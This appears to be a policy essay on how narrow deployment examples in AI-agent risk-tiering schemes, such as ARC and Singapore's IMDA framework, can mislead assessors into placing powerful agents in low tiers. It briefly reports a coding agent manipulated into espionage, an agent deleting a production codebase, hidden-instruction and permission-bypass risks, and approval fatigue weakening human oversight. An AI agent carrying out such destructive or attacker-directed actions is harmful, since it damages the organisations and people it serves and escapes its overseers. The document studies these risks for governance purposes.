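# Narrow deployment examples and the misplacement of AI agents in risk tiers

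## Risk tiers, AI agents and the role of examples

Governments and companies increasingly sort AI systems into risk tiers. A system's tier determines which duties or safeguards apply to it, including how much testing it needs, who must approve it, and how closely someone monitors it once it is running. People who write tiering schemes usually explain the tiers with familiar products or uses, such as a help-desk bot or a code-completion tool. These deployment examples make a scheme easier to apply, but they can also mislead, because a system may share a name and a selling point with an example but differ from it in whatever makes the system dangerous.

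A software company might use an AI agent to help its staff write and fix programs. An engineer there would call it a coding assistant. A security officer would call it a system that can run commands with company credentials, because it opens a terminal, logs in to the cloud account and makes changes there. Both descriptions are true, but the first suggests a low or middle risk tier and the second a high one.

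At least one current scheme allows both readings. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, name Claude Code and Codex as examples of coding assistants, and both products can work as agents. But the coding assistant they score to show the method is an autocomplete tool that only offers suggestions, and it falls in Tier 2, the middle of three tiers. They expect a coding assistant with access to production systems (the live systems a business runs on) to fall in the top tier. They label the scored tool as autocomplete and tell users to assess the actual system rather than its type, so a careful reader will get the right answer. But a reader who looks up "coding assistant" in the results could find Tier 2 and stop there.

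### What a tier decides

Tiers exist because nobody has the time and money to scrutinise every system fully. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which proposes a lifecycle for building agents, says that evidence and oversight should increase with deployment risk. In the scheme from Liu and colleagues, the lowest tier calls for measures such as documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. The middle tier adds limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. In the top tier, an organisation may need outside validation, reports to a regulator and approval from its board before launch. For the agent with company credentials, a difference of one tier could determine whether anyone outside the team ever examines it.

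*Trustworthy Agentic AI* sets out a lifecycle in which a team defines the risk tier at the specification stage, together with the scope of the task. There may be little to test at that point, so the team relies on a description of what it means to build. Whether that description says "coding assistant" or "runs commands with credentials" affects which tier the team chooses.

In the European Union, some risk tiers have legal force. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) describes a pyramid with prohibited practices at the top, followed by high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and a large remainder that the Act does not regulate. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, fall under separate rules that depend on their capabilities.

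### Capability, permissions and intended purpose

As a working definition, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment service. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. In their definitions, OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and tool use. Users are often unsure as well. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it. A classifier can therefore learn rather little from the word "agent" on a form, and probably less from "assistant".

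It helps to distinguish an AI system's capability, permissions and intended purpose, which product names tend to blur. Capability is what the system can do, whatever its maker sells it for. Permissions are the tools, data and authority to act that someone gives it in a particular deployment. Intended purpose is the use that the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. "Coding assistant" describes a purpose, while "can run commands with company credentials" mostly describes permissions and implies some capability. Removing the credentials leaves the capability unchanged, and a much weaker model with the same credentials may still wipe a database by accident.

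Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate autonomy from an agent's other properties. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that can call only a calculator might run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools might ask for feedback before continuing. They describe a single agent, with the same model, tools and computer, at five autonomy levels that range from a user who directs everything to a user who can only watch. They also propose certificates that state an agent's maximum autonomy level. Adding a tool, such as one that can manipulate a database, could invalidate the certificate. On that view, a classification applies to a particular configuration rather than to a whole product, since a product can have many configurations and an update may add another.

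Policymakers differ over which property should matter most, and Singapore's framework for agents uses several. In its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry (MDDI) asks organisations to choose suitable use cases and to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. The framework itself, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, covers use cases and permissions under separate headings.

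The EU's high-risk rules depend much more on intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the Act's definition of intended purpose and distinguish it from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside it. To discourage providers from exploiting this distinction, the Commission says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote those uses. Still, Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) advises the law firm's clients to draft promotional materials and instructions carefully, and to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they plan to sell a high-risk system. This is ordinary legal advice, but it also means that a change of wording can move a system between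 tiers without any change to the software.

### Four roles an example can play

Whether an example can move an agent from one tier to another depends on the job the example does.

In its most modest role, an example only illustrates a rule, and the rule settles the tier. Some legislatures have put this in statute. Section 23 of the New Zealand Parliament's *Legislation Act 2019* provides that an example does not limit the provision it illustrates. Under section 15AD of the Australian Parliament's *Acts Interpretation Act 1901*, an example is not exhaustive and may extend the provision. In neither country should an example narrow a rule. No interpretation act applies to a company's internal risk rubric, but if everyone read agent schemes this way, nobody could argue that an agent with company credentials escapes the top tier merely because it looks unlike the examples listed there.

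Examples can also mark a boundary when the drafter names cases on either side of it. The European Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk, to show which cases are in scope. Many systems could fall between two such examples, but a provider whose system closely resembles one of them will reasonably give it the same classification.

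An example serves as precedent when readers compare a new case with it and carry over its answer. In *Regulating by Example*, Morse and Osofsky (2018) argue that the examples in US agency regulations should be read this way. They hold that examples make law, have the same weight as the rest of the regulation, and call for the kind of analogical reasoning that judges apply to earlier decisions. They acknowledge that courts disagree about this.

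Reasoning from precedent includes a safeguard, because a good reasoner also looks for differences that matter. *Exemplary Reasoning* (Brewer, 1996) analyses how lawyers distinguish cases that seem alike. In one of its cases, *Mills v. Wyman*, a stranger nursed a dying man, and the man's father afterwards promised to repay the stranger. The common law generally did not count past services as support for a binding promise, so the timing mattered. Someone who knew only that a father had promised to pay for his son's care would have missed it. An AI agent's credentials matter in the same way, and the phrase "coding assistant" leaves them out.

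Finally, an apparent example can be an entry in a list that is itself the rule. Such an entry is not strictly an example, because there is no wider rule for it to illustrate. Annex III, the AI Act's list of stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, works this way. Under the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a provider establishes the intended purpose and then looks for a match in the list. Readers cannot always tell whether a list is the whole rule or only illustrates one. NSW Legislation's *Legislative definitions*, a drafting paper from New South Wales, notes that a definition may be exhaustive or inclusive, and that drafters usually make clear which, but readers sometimes have to work it out from the context.

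When a list defines a tier, adding or deleting an entry changes which systems belong to that tier. Precedents change placements whenever somebody reasons by comparison, and boundary cases change them for systems near the boundary between tiers. A pure illustration should not change any placement, because a reader who applied the rule correctly would reach the same tier without it.

In practice, though, readers decide what role an example plays. Morse and Osofsky point to a natural inclination among regulated parties to treat examples as law. A product manager with a deadline can treat an illustration as a precedent even if its drafter thought it harmless.

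### Two kinds of error

Under-classification means placing a system in a lower tier than its risk warrants. The system then runs without safeguards it should have had, and the resulting harm often falls on people who did not choose the tier. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, summarising the Singapore framework, mentions an agent that deletes a production codebase. Liu and colleagues recount a more serious case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into conducting espionage against roughly 30 targets, and the agent carried out some 80 to 90% of the attack autonomously. The episode is poor evidence about classification schemes, because no company's risk tier would have bound the attackers, but it is good evidence of how much a system described as a "coding assistant" can do.

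Over-classification means placing a system in a higher tier than its risk warrants. A harmless tool then goes through unnecessary tests, approvals and paperwork, and reaches its users late or never. Liu and colleagues take seriously the objection that their own scheme could over-classify systems. They mention ambient voice technology in Britain's National Health Service, which went ahead despite high-risk features, and credit it with a drastic gain in clinical efficiency. Over-classification can also reduce safety, because reviewers spend time on harmless chatbots that they could have spent on agents with access to credentials.

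Complaints are a bad guide to whether products are more often placed too high or too low. A team whose product is placed too high notices at once and complains, but a team whose product is placed too low has no reason to speak up, so the mistake can stay hidden until something breaks. Correcting one error can also make the other more common. If a scheme's example of a coding assistant were an agent connected to production instead of an autocomplete tool, some plain autocomplete tools would presumably be placed too high.

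### Three claims of rising strength

The suspicion that narrow examples cause dangerous agents to be placed in too low a risk tier combines three claims, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that examples affect placement at all. Researchers could test it by giving two randomly chosen groups the same rules and the same description of an agent, showing examples to only one group, and comparing the tiers they choose. A reliable difference in either direction would be enough to support the claim, even if nobody knew the correct tier.

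A stronger claim is that narrow commercial examples lead readers to place agents in lower tiers. To support this claim, an experiment has to show help-desk bots and autocomplete tools to one group and more powerful agents to another, and find that the first group chooses lower tiers. Even that result would not establish under-classification, because readers without examples might place everything too high out of caution, and the narrow examples would then be correcting the error. To tell an error from a correction, researchers need a reference tier for each agent, set by people who have examined its tools and permissions. They also need harmless agents in the sample to detect when readers place agents too high.

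Real placements are harder to interpret than experimental ones. If an auditor finds many agents placed in too low a tier, the examples may have misled people, but providers also save money in a lower tier, and the advice from Wilson Sonsini shows that they have reason to choose their words with the tier in mind. To attribute the misplacements to the examples, the auditor would need something like a scheme that changed its examples but kept its rules, with placements recorded before and after the change.

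The strongest claim is that the examples' downward push is largest for the most dangerous capabilities. Testing this requires a set of agents that share a label but differ in what they can do. If the claim is right, the gap between the groups should widen as capability rises. However, on a three-tier scale, an agent that belongs in Tier 3 can fall two steps, one that belongs in Tier 2 can fall one, and one that belongs in Tier 1 cannot fall at all. Random carelessness would therefore produce larger average falls at the top even if the examples had no effect. A fair test would use a finer scale, or compare agents that belong in the same tier for different reasons. The effect could also run the other way, since an alarming capability stated plainly in the description might make a reader stop trusting the example.

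### Why schemes use examples at all

One reason to include examples is that the person classifying an AI agent may have no legal training. Under the AI Act, the provider makes the first assessment, as the European Commission explains, and the market surveillance authorities supervise it. In a small firm, the job may fall to an engineer or a product manager. To apply Liu and colleagues' rubric, that person has to decide whether an agent has "cross-domain" reach, and most people would want to see an example first.

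Vague rules also do harm. *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) compares precise rules, which tell people in advance what they may do, with open standards, whose meaning for a given act is settled only afterwards by a court or agency. Uncertainty about a standard can deter law-abiding people from doing useful things. Precise rules avoid this but take a lot of work to write. An example gives some of the same predictability with fairly little work, and it suits a field whose central term has no agreed definition.

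Lawmakers used this device long before AI. Thomas Babington Macaulay, who led the drafting of India's Penal Code in the 1830s, filled it with short factual illustrations. According to The Week's *Learning from Macaulay* (2019), he wanted to make the code's meaning clear and leave nothing to judicial interpretation. A book review on the blog Law and Other Things reports that ordinary people of his time could relate well to the illustrations, and that courts have had to clarify parts of the code ever since.

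## How agent classification schemes assign a tier

ARC, the framework in which Liu and colleagues score an autocomplete tool as a Tier 2 coding assistant, is an online questionnaire. Someone at the organisation that built the AI agent fills it in, and a formula turns the answers into a tier.

The user starts by choosing the agent's type from seven options: autonomous agents, coding assistants, decision support systems, physical agents, knowledge assistants, tool-using agents and transaction agents. Liu and colleagues define each type in a sentence with one or two examples, such as a deep research agent for the autonomous type and a Waymo car for the physical one. The types overlap. For example, a coding agent that queries a database is also a tool-using agent, and if it runs unattended, it is also an autonomous agent.

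The type has no score, but it changes the rest of the form. One checklist covers six properties, such as pursuing a goal or acting on the environment, and some boxes are unavailable for certain types. For example, "Action" may be missing for knowledge assistants because Liu and colleagues assume that these do not act on their environment. The checklist does not affect the tier. However, the formula leaves out any risk dimension that does not apply to the chosen type, and a missing dimension cannot produce a high score. This may rarely matter, since all seven types have a full set of scores in the published results.

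The user then picks an autonomy level from L1 to L5 and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Six dimensions cover the agent's autonomy, the scope of its decisions, its authority to act, its control over other agents, whether its actions trigger further actions, and whether anyone can undo them. Two cover how many systems it reaches and how many people a failure would affect. The other four concern data, including how long the agent remembers things and how sensitive its data is. Each score has a short description. For memory, 1 means none, 2 means memory within a session, and 3 means long-term memory.

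For coding assistants, the user also chooses one of four deployment models, from autocomplete inside an editor to an agent connected to production systems. This choice does not enter the formula either, but Liu and colleagues include it so that users can check their autonomy level against examples of coding assistants. They want the examples to influence the users' answers, which determine the tier.

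### The highest-dimension rule

Liu and colleagues use what they call a "critical dimension" approach, in which an agent's highest score across twelve dimensions determines its tier. A single 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, as does autonomy level L5. An agent whose highest score is 2 belongs in Tier 2, and an agent that scores 1 on every dimension belongs in Tier 1. Autonomy levels L3 and L4 can also move an agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2 in borderline cases.

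Under the formula, an agent also qualifies for Tier 2 if its scores average 1.5 or more. Liu and colleagues keep this rule to separate low risk from medium, but it never changes the result. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and any such score already lifts the agent out of Tier 1.

The argument for the rule is that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. A short memory and a single user do not make an agent any safer at handling regulated medical data. The drawback is that Tier 1 becomes very hard to reach. A chatbot that remembers the start of a conversation scores 2 for memory, so it cannot be in the lowest tier even if it only recommends films.

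The rule also makes random scoring errors more likely to raise an agent's tier than to lower it. Suppose an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each dimension, independently of the others. For a harmless agent, the chance of at least one wrong 3 across twelve dimensions is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, and one is enough to over-classify it. Under-classifying an agent that deserves four 3s would take four separate mistakes.

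An error caused by a misleading example is unlikely to be random, though. An assessor who pictures an autocomplete tool while scoring an agent with production access may understate the agent's authority, its reach and how hard its actions are to undo. The highest-dimension rule protects against one low score among accurate ones, but not against a wrong picture that lowers all of the high scores together.

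### Seven worked profiles

To show the method, Liu and colleagues scored a typical profile for each type:

| Agent type | Profile they scored | Number of 3s | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | Operations, customer service and planning agents | 4 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | Agent that calls outside services while a human watches | 2 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Physical agent | Vehicles, surgical robots, industrial machines | 4 | 1.92 | 3 |
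| Decision support | Q&A agent, with regulated data | 1 | 1.42 | 3 |
| Transaction agent | Purchasing, payments, claims, inventory | 0 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Coding assistant | Autocomplete in a code editor | 0 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | FAQ agents, chatbots over internal documents | 0 | 1.17 | 2 |

Liu and colleagues define the transaction type by its ability to execute financial or commercial actions, yet they give its profile a 1 for action authority, which the rubric describes as "read-only or advisory". Full authority to execute transactions is a 3. Changing the score to 3 raises the total from 15 to 17 and the average from 1.25 to 1.42, and moves the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. The new average is still below 1.5, so the tier changes only because of the highest-dimension rule.

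A score of 2 would leave the agent in Tier 2, and for some agents that score is arguably right. The rubric describes a 2 as creating or modifying content, and it has no entry for an agent that can make payments only up to a limit. IMDA describes such an agent at Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly payroll run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which records the agent can use and how much it can transfer, and the hardware blocks anything else. Reasonable assessors could disagree about whether that agent has "full" authority.

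A score of 1 is much harder to defend, because Liu and colleagues describe these agents as executing actions autonomously. They also give the type a 1 for reversibility, meaning its actions are fully reversible, but IMDA lists payments as an example of irreversible actions. Liu and colleagues concede that Tier 2 is arguably the lowest tier for any customer-facing transaction agent, and that extra features would easily raise the tier.

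Coding assistants show the opposite inconsistency. The autocomplete tool falls in Tier 2 because it remembers the session and may see confidential source code, but Liu and colleagues' list of deployment models gives Tier 1 as the expected tier for such tools. They expect an agent that edits files with approval to fall in Tier 2. An agent that works for half an hour or more and may skip approvals comes between that one and the production-connected agent in Tier 3, and they expect it to fall in Tier 2 or 3. The autocomplete profile has the same twelve scores as the profile for FAQ bots, so it is little help in scoring the more powerful coding agents.

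Help-desk bots appear in two tiers. A customer service agent that resolves tickets on its own is one of the examples given for the autonomous profile, in Tier 3, while a customer-facing FAQ agent is a knowledge assistant, in Tier 2. "Q&A agent" is also an example of two types, knowledge assistants in Tier 2 and decision support in Tier 3. Decision support is in Tier 3 because Liu and colleagues assume that some of these systems handle regulated clinical or financial records.

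The paper describes its scores as illustrative and says users must score their own systems. It gives the good example of a knowledge assistant that would rise to Tier 3 if it remembered users across sessions and worked with regulated data. The paper also acknowledges that scoring is subjective and invites suggestions for better definitions and examples.

This is a fair answer for anyone who wanted to look up a tier and skip the scoring, but it works less well for the transaction profile. A user scoring a payment agent still has to decide what counts as a 1 for action authority, and a natural place to look is the worked profile, which gives a 1 to an agent that makes payments. The example would then serve as a precedent for that score, and under the highest-dimension rule a single score can determine the tier.

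### Which way the profiles lean

The seven profiles show no general bias toward lower tiers. Four are in Tier 3, the top tier, and none are in Tier 1. The profile for autonomous agents is in Tier 3 even though it describes ordinary business products that monitor systems, answer customers and carry out plans, with no attacker or weapon involved. Someone who knew only an agent's type and copied its tier from the table would choose the top tier more often than not.

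Placing an agent in Tier 3 just because it counts as a "tool-using agent" could easily rank a harmless agent too high. Almost every AI agent uses tools, so almost every agent could end up there, including a calendar agent that can only read its owner's diary.

The profiles also come from different points in each type's range. For physical agents, Liu and colleagues chose the autonomy level with the riskiest case in mind, and for tool-using agents they deliberately chose something in the middle. For coding assistants, they chose the mildest of their four deployment models. If they had chosen the production-connected model, five of the seven types would presumably be in Tier 3. The tiers in the table therefore depend a good deal on which system represents each type. The danger of under-classification is greatest for coding and transaction agents, because those names cover a wide range of systems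 and the profiles describe mild ones.

### Five levels of autonomy

ARC takes its autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues, who illustrate all five with the same agent. The agent can browse the web, operate ordinary software, run code and write documents, and the user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

At L1 the user is an operator. They plan the work and open the web browser, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked and completes lines of code. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and keeps some tasks, and either can hand work to the other. In the example, the agent reads the reports and the user analyses the data.

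At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent does most of the work and asks which topics to explore further. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but cannot take over. At L4 the user is only an approver, and the agent contacts them when it gets stuck or reaches a step that needs permission, such as a login page. At L5 the user is an observer who receives a finished report. They can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

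Because the model, tools and task stay the same, this example doesn't imply that L1 is for weak agents. However, the task is harmless at every level, so readers see how an agent's independence grows but never see the same independence applied to a dangerous task, such as changing a hospital's access controls.

Feng and colleagues also name products at each level, as of June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot at L1 and OpenAI's Operator, which works in a web browser, at L2. Coding products alone span at least two levels, with Replit Agent and GitHub's Copilot agent at L3 and Devin at L4. They list two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at L5.

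Other writers place some of the same products at different levels. Feng and colleagues put Gemini Deep Research at L3, while Liu and colleagues give deep research agents as an example of their autonomous type and say that most tools of that type would be at L5. The difference matters in ARC because L3 counts as medium risk, while L5 is enough by itself for Tier 3. A product's name is a poor guide to its autonomy level, and probably becomes less reliable with each release.

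ARC also separates L4 from L5 more sharply than Feng and colleagues' own argument supports. They compare an L5 agent that can earn revenue alone with an L4 agent that can do so once a user clicks "approve", and conclude that the two pose similar risks. ARC rates the L4 agent as medium risk and the L5 agent as high, unless one of the twelve scores raises the L4 agent to high as well.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level by testing it, so that evaluators wouldn't need to compare it with products. Evaluators would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it failed, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passed. The least help it needed to pass would indicate its level. Testing an L1 agent could take five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting from a guess to skip some of them.

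### Other ways to combine autonomy, access and impact

Jim Reavis, the chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sketches a rival scale for discussion in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026). It has six levels, from 0 to 5. The Level 0 example is a chatbot that can only answer questions. At Level 1, a coding assistant writes and runs code, but a developer approves each action. At Level 2, the developer approves a whole plan for reorganising a codebase. At Level 3, an agent can approve expenses of up to $1,000 and must refer larger ones to a human. Level 4 includes agents that monitor a company's security and fix problems themselves. Reavis thinks that no business should deploy a Level 5 agent today.

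Reavis suggests that a Level 1 system might need only a business owner's approval and a yearly review, while a Level 4 system should need an executive's approval and perhaps a weekly review. The coding assistant in his example can execute code, so a team that remembered the example but forgot the approvals could give a powerful agent very light supervision. But he also writes that autonomy alone does not determine risk, and he proposes a grid that sets controls according to both autonomy and capability.

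Reavis's numbers do not match those of Feng and colleagues. At his Level 4, humans watch for anomalies and intervene when something looks wrong, which is closer to Feng and colleagues' observer at L5 than to their approver at L4. His Level 5 agent can set its own goals. Someone who used Reavis's scale to place an agent at "Level 4" and entered that number in ARC could record medium autonomy where Feng and colleagues would record the maximum. The agent would then be under-classified because the scales are numbered differently, even without a misleading example.

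Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, use five levels to work out who should pay when an agent causes harm. They borrow the idea from British law on self-driving vehicles, under which responsibility moves from the driver to the manufacturer or developer as the vehicle takes control. They assign an agent's level by considering how general its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools. Users would carry most of the liability at the lower levels, with more of it shifting to developers at the higher ones.

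These properties can suggest different levels for the same agent. An agent that has full web access but asks its user before every click seems to belong at a high level for access and a low level for control. The examples do not settle such cases either. Soder and colleagues describe Devin and The AI Scientist as early agents with some, but limited, autonomy, while Feng and colleagues put them at L4 and L5 only two months later.

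A formula can settle such conflicts, but it has to give each property a weight. *Recursive Governance* (2026) uses R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T, where I is the agent's impact, A its autonomy and T the risk from its access to tools. Impact goes up to 10, autonomy up to 5 and tool risk up to 20, so the maximum score is 38. Its tiers are numbered in the opposite order to ARC's, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. Tier 1 starts at 28.5, and Tier 3 covers everything below 15.2.

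Tools can add at most 8 points, so access to tools can never lift an agent out of the lowest tier by itself. Multiplying impact by autonomy has an even larger effect. An agent with the maximum score for impact and for tools, but an autonomy score of 1, gets 6 + 8 = 14 points and stays in the lowest tier. In ARC, a 3 for reach across systems would put the same agent in the highest tier. The lower placement makes sense if a human actually checks every action. However, IMDA warns that people who approve agents' actions all day become tired and start to trust the system too much. When that happens, the low autonomy score understates the risk, and the rest of the formula does little to correct it.

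### Singapore's paired examples

The May 2026 version of IMDA's framework has no fixed tiers. Organisations assess each use of an agent against factors that affect how severe and how likely a failure would be. These factors include the agent's access to sensitive data, the range of actions it can take, whether they are reversible, its autonomy and its exposure to outside systems.

IMDA illustrates each factor with a pair of examples that differ mainly in that factor. It compares an agent that can only read a database with one that can write to it, and an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to move, with one that sends emails outside the company. The pairs show readers which difference matters, whereas with a single typical product, readers have to guess which of its features put it in its tier.

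A diagram in the framework shows a software engineering agent in four settings. In the most restricted, the agent can list files but needs approval to read them. In the second, it can search and read any file without approval but cannot change anything. In the third, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. In the fourth, it can browse the web, write code, run tests and release changes independently. The agent has the same job title in all four settings, so a reader cannot infer the risk from the title.

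IMDA also includes real products with wide permissions. Tencent's CodeBuddy, which IMDA describes as a coding assistant, can use a terminal, call outside services and deploy code. By default, it can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or run commands. IMDA uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through chat apps, mainly as a warning. OpenClaw launched with limited security controls, and IMDA advises against using it in its default form in critical systems or giving a single agent unrestricted access.

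Singaporean authorities have since given the public similar advice. In November 2026 they warned people not to give AI agents the same broad access and trust they would give human assistants, according to CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026). Calling an agent an "assistant" on a product page tends to encourage people to do so. The framework may also change, because the government is reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

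One company in IMDA's framework, Dayos, built tiers. Dayos automates office work and uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It assigns a tier to each request rather than to the agent, based on how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically check each step. About 60% of tickets fall in the lowest tier, and the agent resolves them without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent suggests a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include releases to production and security changes.

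This avoids the need for one tier to cover everything a help-desk agent does, but the examples still need care. "Access requests" are in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, although granting access normally means modifying permissions. Password resets are also in the lowest tier, because they do little damage and are fully reversible. That is true when the right person asks, but if an impostor asks, the company can change the password back without being able to undo what the impostor did in the meantime. Dayos audits a sample of these tickets every two weeks, which should reveal some mistakes, but only after they have happened.

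The agent an organisation considers riskiest may not be the one with the widest permissions. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in the same framework, runs 26 internal agents that have access to as much company information as possible. It considered a single agent that answers questions from the public riskier, because outsiders could manipulate it. The company restricted that agent's data and had employees check incoming messages. An example chosen only for its wide permissions would not have shown this danger.

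### What the examples have in common

| Scheme | Sorts by | Examples | Wide permissions or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Highest of twelve scores, and autonomy level | One profile for each agent type | Production-connected coding agents, but the scored one is autocomplete; no misuse in the profiles |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | One research task at five levels, and named products | Browser and code execution at every level; no misuse |
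| Reavis | How much humans approve or supervise | Coding, expenses, cloud operations | Agents that change company systems by themselves; no misuse |
| Soder and colleagues | Generality, control and access to tools | Early agents such as Operator and Devin | Very open-ended access at Level 5 |
| IMDA | Factors for impact and likelihood, with no fixed tiers | Paired illustrations and company cases | OpenClaw, and a coding agent that releases its own changes; attacks by outsiders |

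Agents with wide permissions are easy to find in these schemes, but examples of deliberate misuse are much rarer. IMDA's pairs include agents that outsiders might attack through untrusted web pages, but none shows a user who intends harm. Liu and colleagues discuss the misuse of coding agents in their introduction and list 20 risk factors for coding assistants, including hidden instructions and modes that bypass permissions. That list replaces a general checklist that does not affect the tier.

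A reasonable explanation for the gap is that most of these schemes are for organisations that want to deploy agents responsibly, and criminals will not use them. But somebody else can still turn an honest organisation's agent against it, and an assessor who has seen only examples of well-behaved agents may not think to score that risk.

The commercial examples resemble the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 deployed agents, of which 13 are platforms for automating business work, 12 are chat products and 5 work in a web browser. Their makers mostly advertise research, office workflows and tasks such as form-filling and booking. An assessor who learns the tiers from FAQ bots and workflow agents will therefore recognise many of the products they assess. Finding out what those products can do is harder because, according to the index, there are significant gaps in what developers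 disclose about safety, evaluation and how their agents interact with other systems.

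## How people generalise from examples to new cases

An assessor who has learned the tiers from FAQ bots and autocomplete tools will eventually face an AI agent that is not much like either. If the rules leave room for doubt, the assessor has to decide which examples the agent most resembles. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement for decades, mostly with shapes and cartoon faces. Lawyers have faced a version of the problem for much longer, when they interpret a general word that comes with a list of specific ones.

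### Judging by resemblance

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people sort new things by comparing them with particular cases they remember. In their theory, a new item reminds people of similar items, and they classify it by the categories of those items. Medin and Schaffer thought this could explain the same behaviour as a popular view at the time, which was that people compare new things with a kind of average of each category, called a prototype. In four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, their theory fitted people's choices better than theories that add up the evidence from each feature separately. Psychologists now call theories like Medin and Schaffer's exemplar models.

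Medin and Schaffer calculate how similar two things are by multiplying their similarities on each feature, rather than adding them. Each similarity ranges from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical), so one large difference can make the overall similarity low, however many other features match. They point out that a mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but nobody judges it to be one.

Multiplication also favours one close match over several partial ones. Suppose each differing feature multiplies the similarity by 0.3. An example that differs from the new item in one feature and another that differs in three have a combined similarity of 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327. Two examples that each differ in two features have a combined similarity of only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, although the total number of differences is the same. If assessors work this way, one example that closely resembles a new agent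 can outweigh several that resemble it vaguely.

People also pay more attention to some features than to others. Someone who suspects that red cards belong in one group and green cards in another may remember little about the shapes on them, so shape will hardly affect how they classify a new card. An assessor who learned the tiers by asking what each product is for might remember that the hiring tool was in the top tier, but not which systems it could access.

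Robert Nosofsky developed the theory further in 1986 and later tested it in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*. He measured how often people confused 16 stimuli with one another and used the errors to build a map on which similar stimuli lie close together. The map, combined with the model, accurately predicted how people would sort the same stimuli in four different tasks. The accuracy depended on assuming that people's attention shifted from task to task, so how similar two things look can depend on the purpose for which people are sorting them.

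For a scheme with a low tier and a high tier, the model can be written as:

chance of choosing "high" = summed similarity to the high-tier examples ÷ summed similarity to all examples

similarity = exp(−c × weighted distance)

The distance here is a "city-block" distance, which is the sum of the differences on each feature, each multiplied by the attention that feature gets. c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, this is still Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule, but features can now vary by degree.

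### A worked case

The following numbers are invented. They describe each system by the sensitivity of its domain, its autonomy and the reach of its tools, on scales from 0 to 1.

| System | Tier | Domain sensitivity | Autonomy | Tool reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help bot | Low | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Code completion | Low | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hiring screener | High | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Credit scorer | High | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
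| New agent | To be decided | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

The new agent might manage a company's cloud account. Its domain sounds dull, but it works mostly alone and can reach almost everything.

Suppose that c is 4 and that the assessor gives domain a weight of 0.7, autonomy 0.3 and tools 0, and so ignores the new agent's reach, which is its most dangerous property. The new agent and the help bot have the same domain score and differ by 0.5 in autonomy, so the distance between them is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and their similarity is exp(−0.6), or 0.549. The new agent's similarity to code completion is 0.487. The hiring screener and the credit scorer are much further away because of their domain, with similarities of 0.084 and 0.094. The high-tier examples therefore contribute 0.178 of the total similarity of 1.214, and the chance of choosing "high" is about 15%.

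Now suppose the high-tier examples also include an infrastructure agent, at (0.1, 0.6, 0.9), and the assessor starts to consider tools, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The similarity between the new agent and the added example is 0.852, and the assessor's chance of choosing "high" rises to about 75%.

Making one change at a time separates the effect of the example from the effect of the weights:

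| Chance of choosing "high" | Original examples | Infrastructure agent added |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor ignores tools (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 15% | 51% |
| Assessor considers tools (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 31% | 75% |

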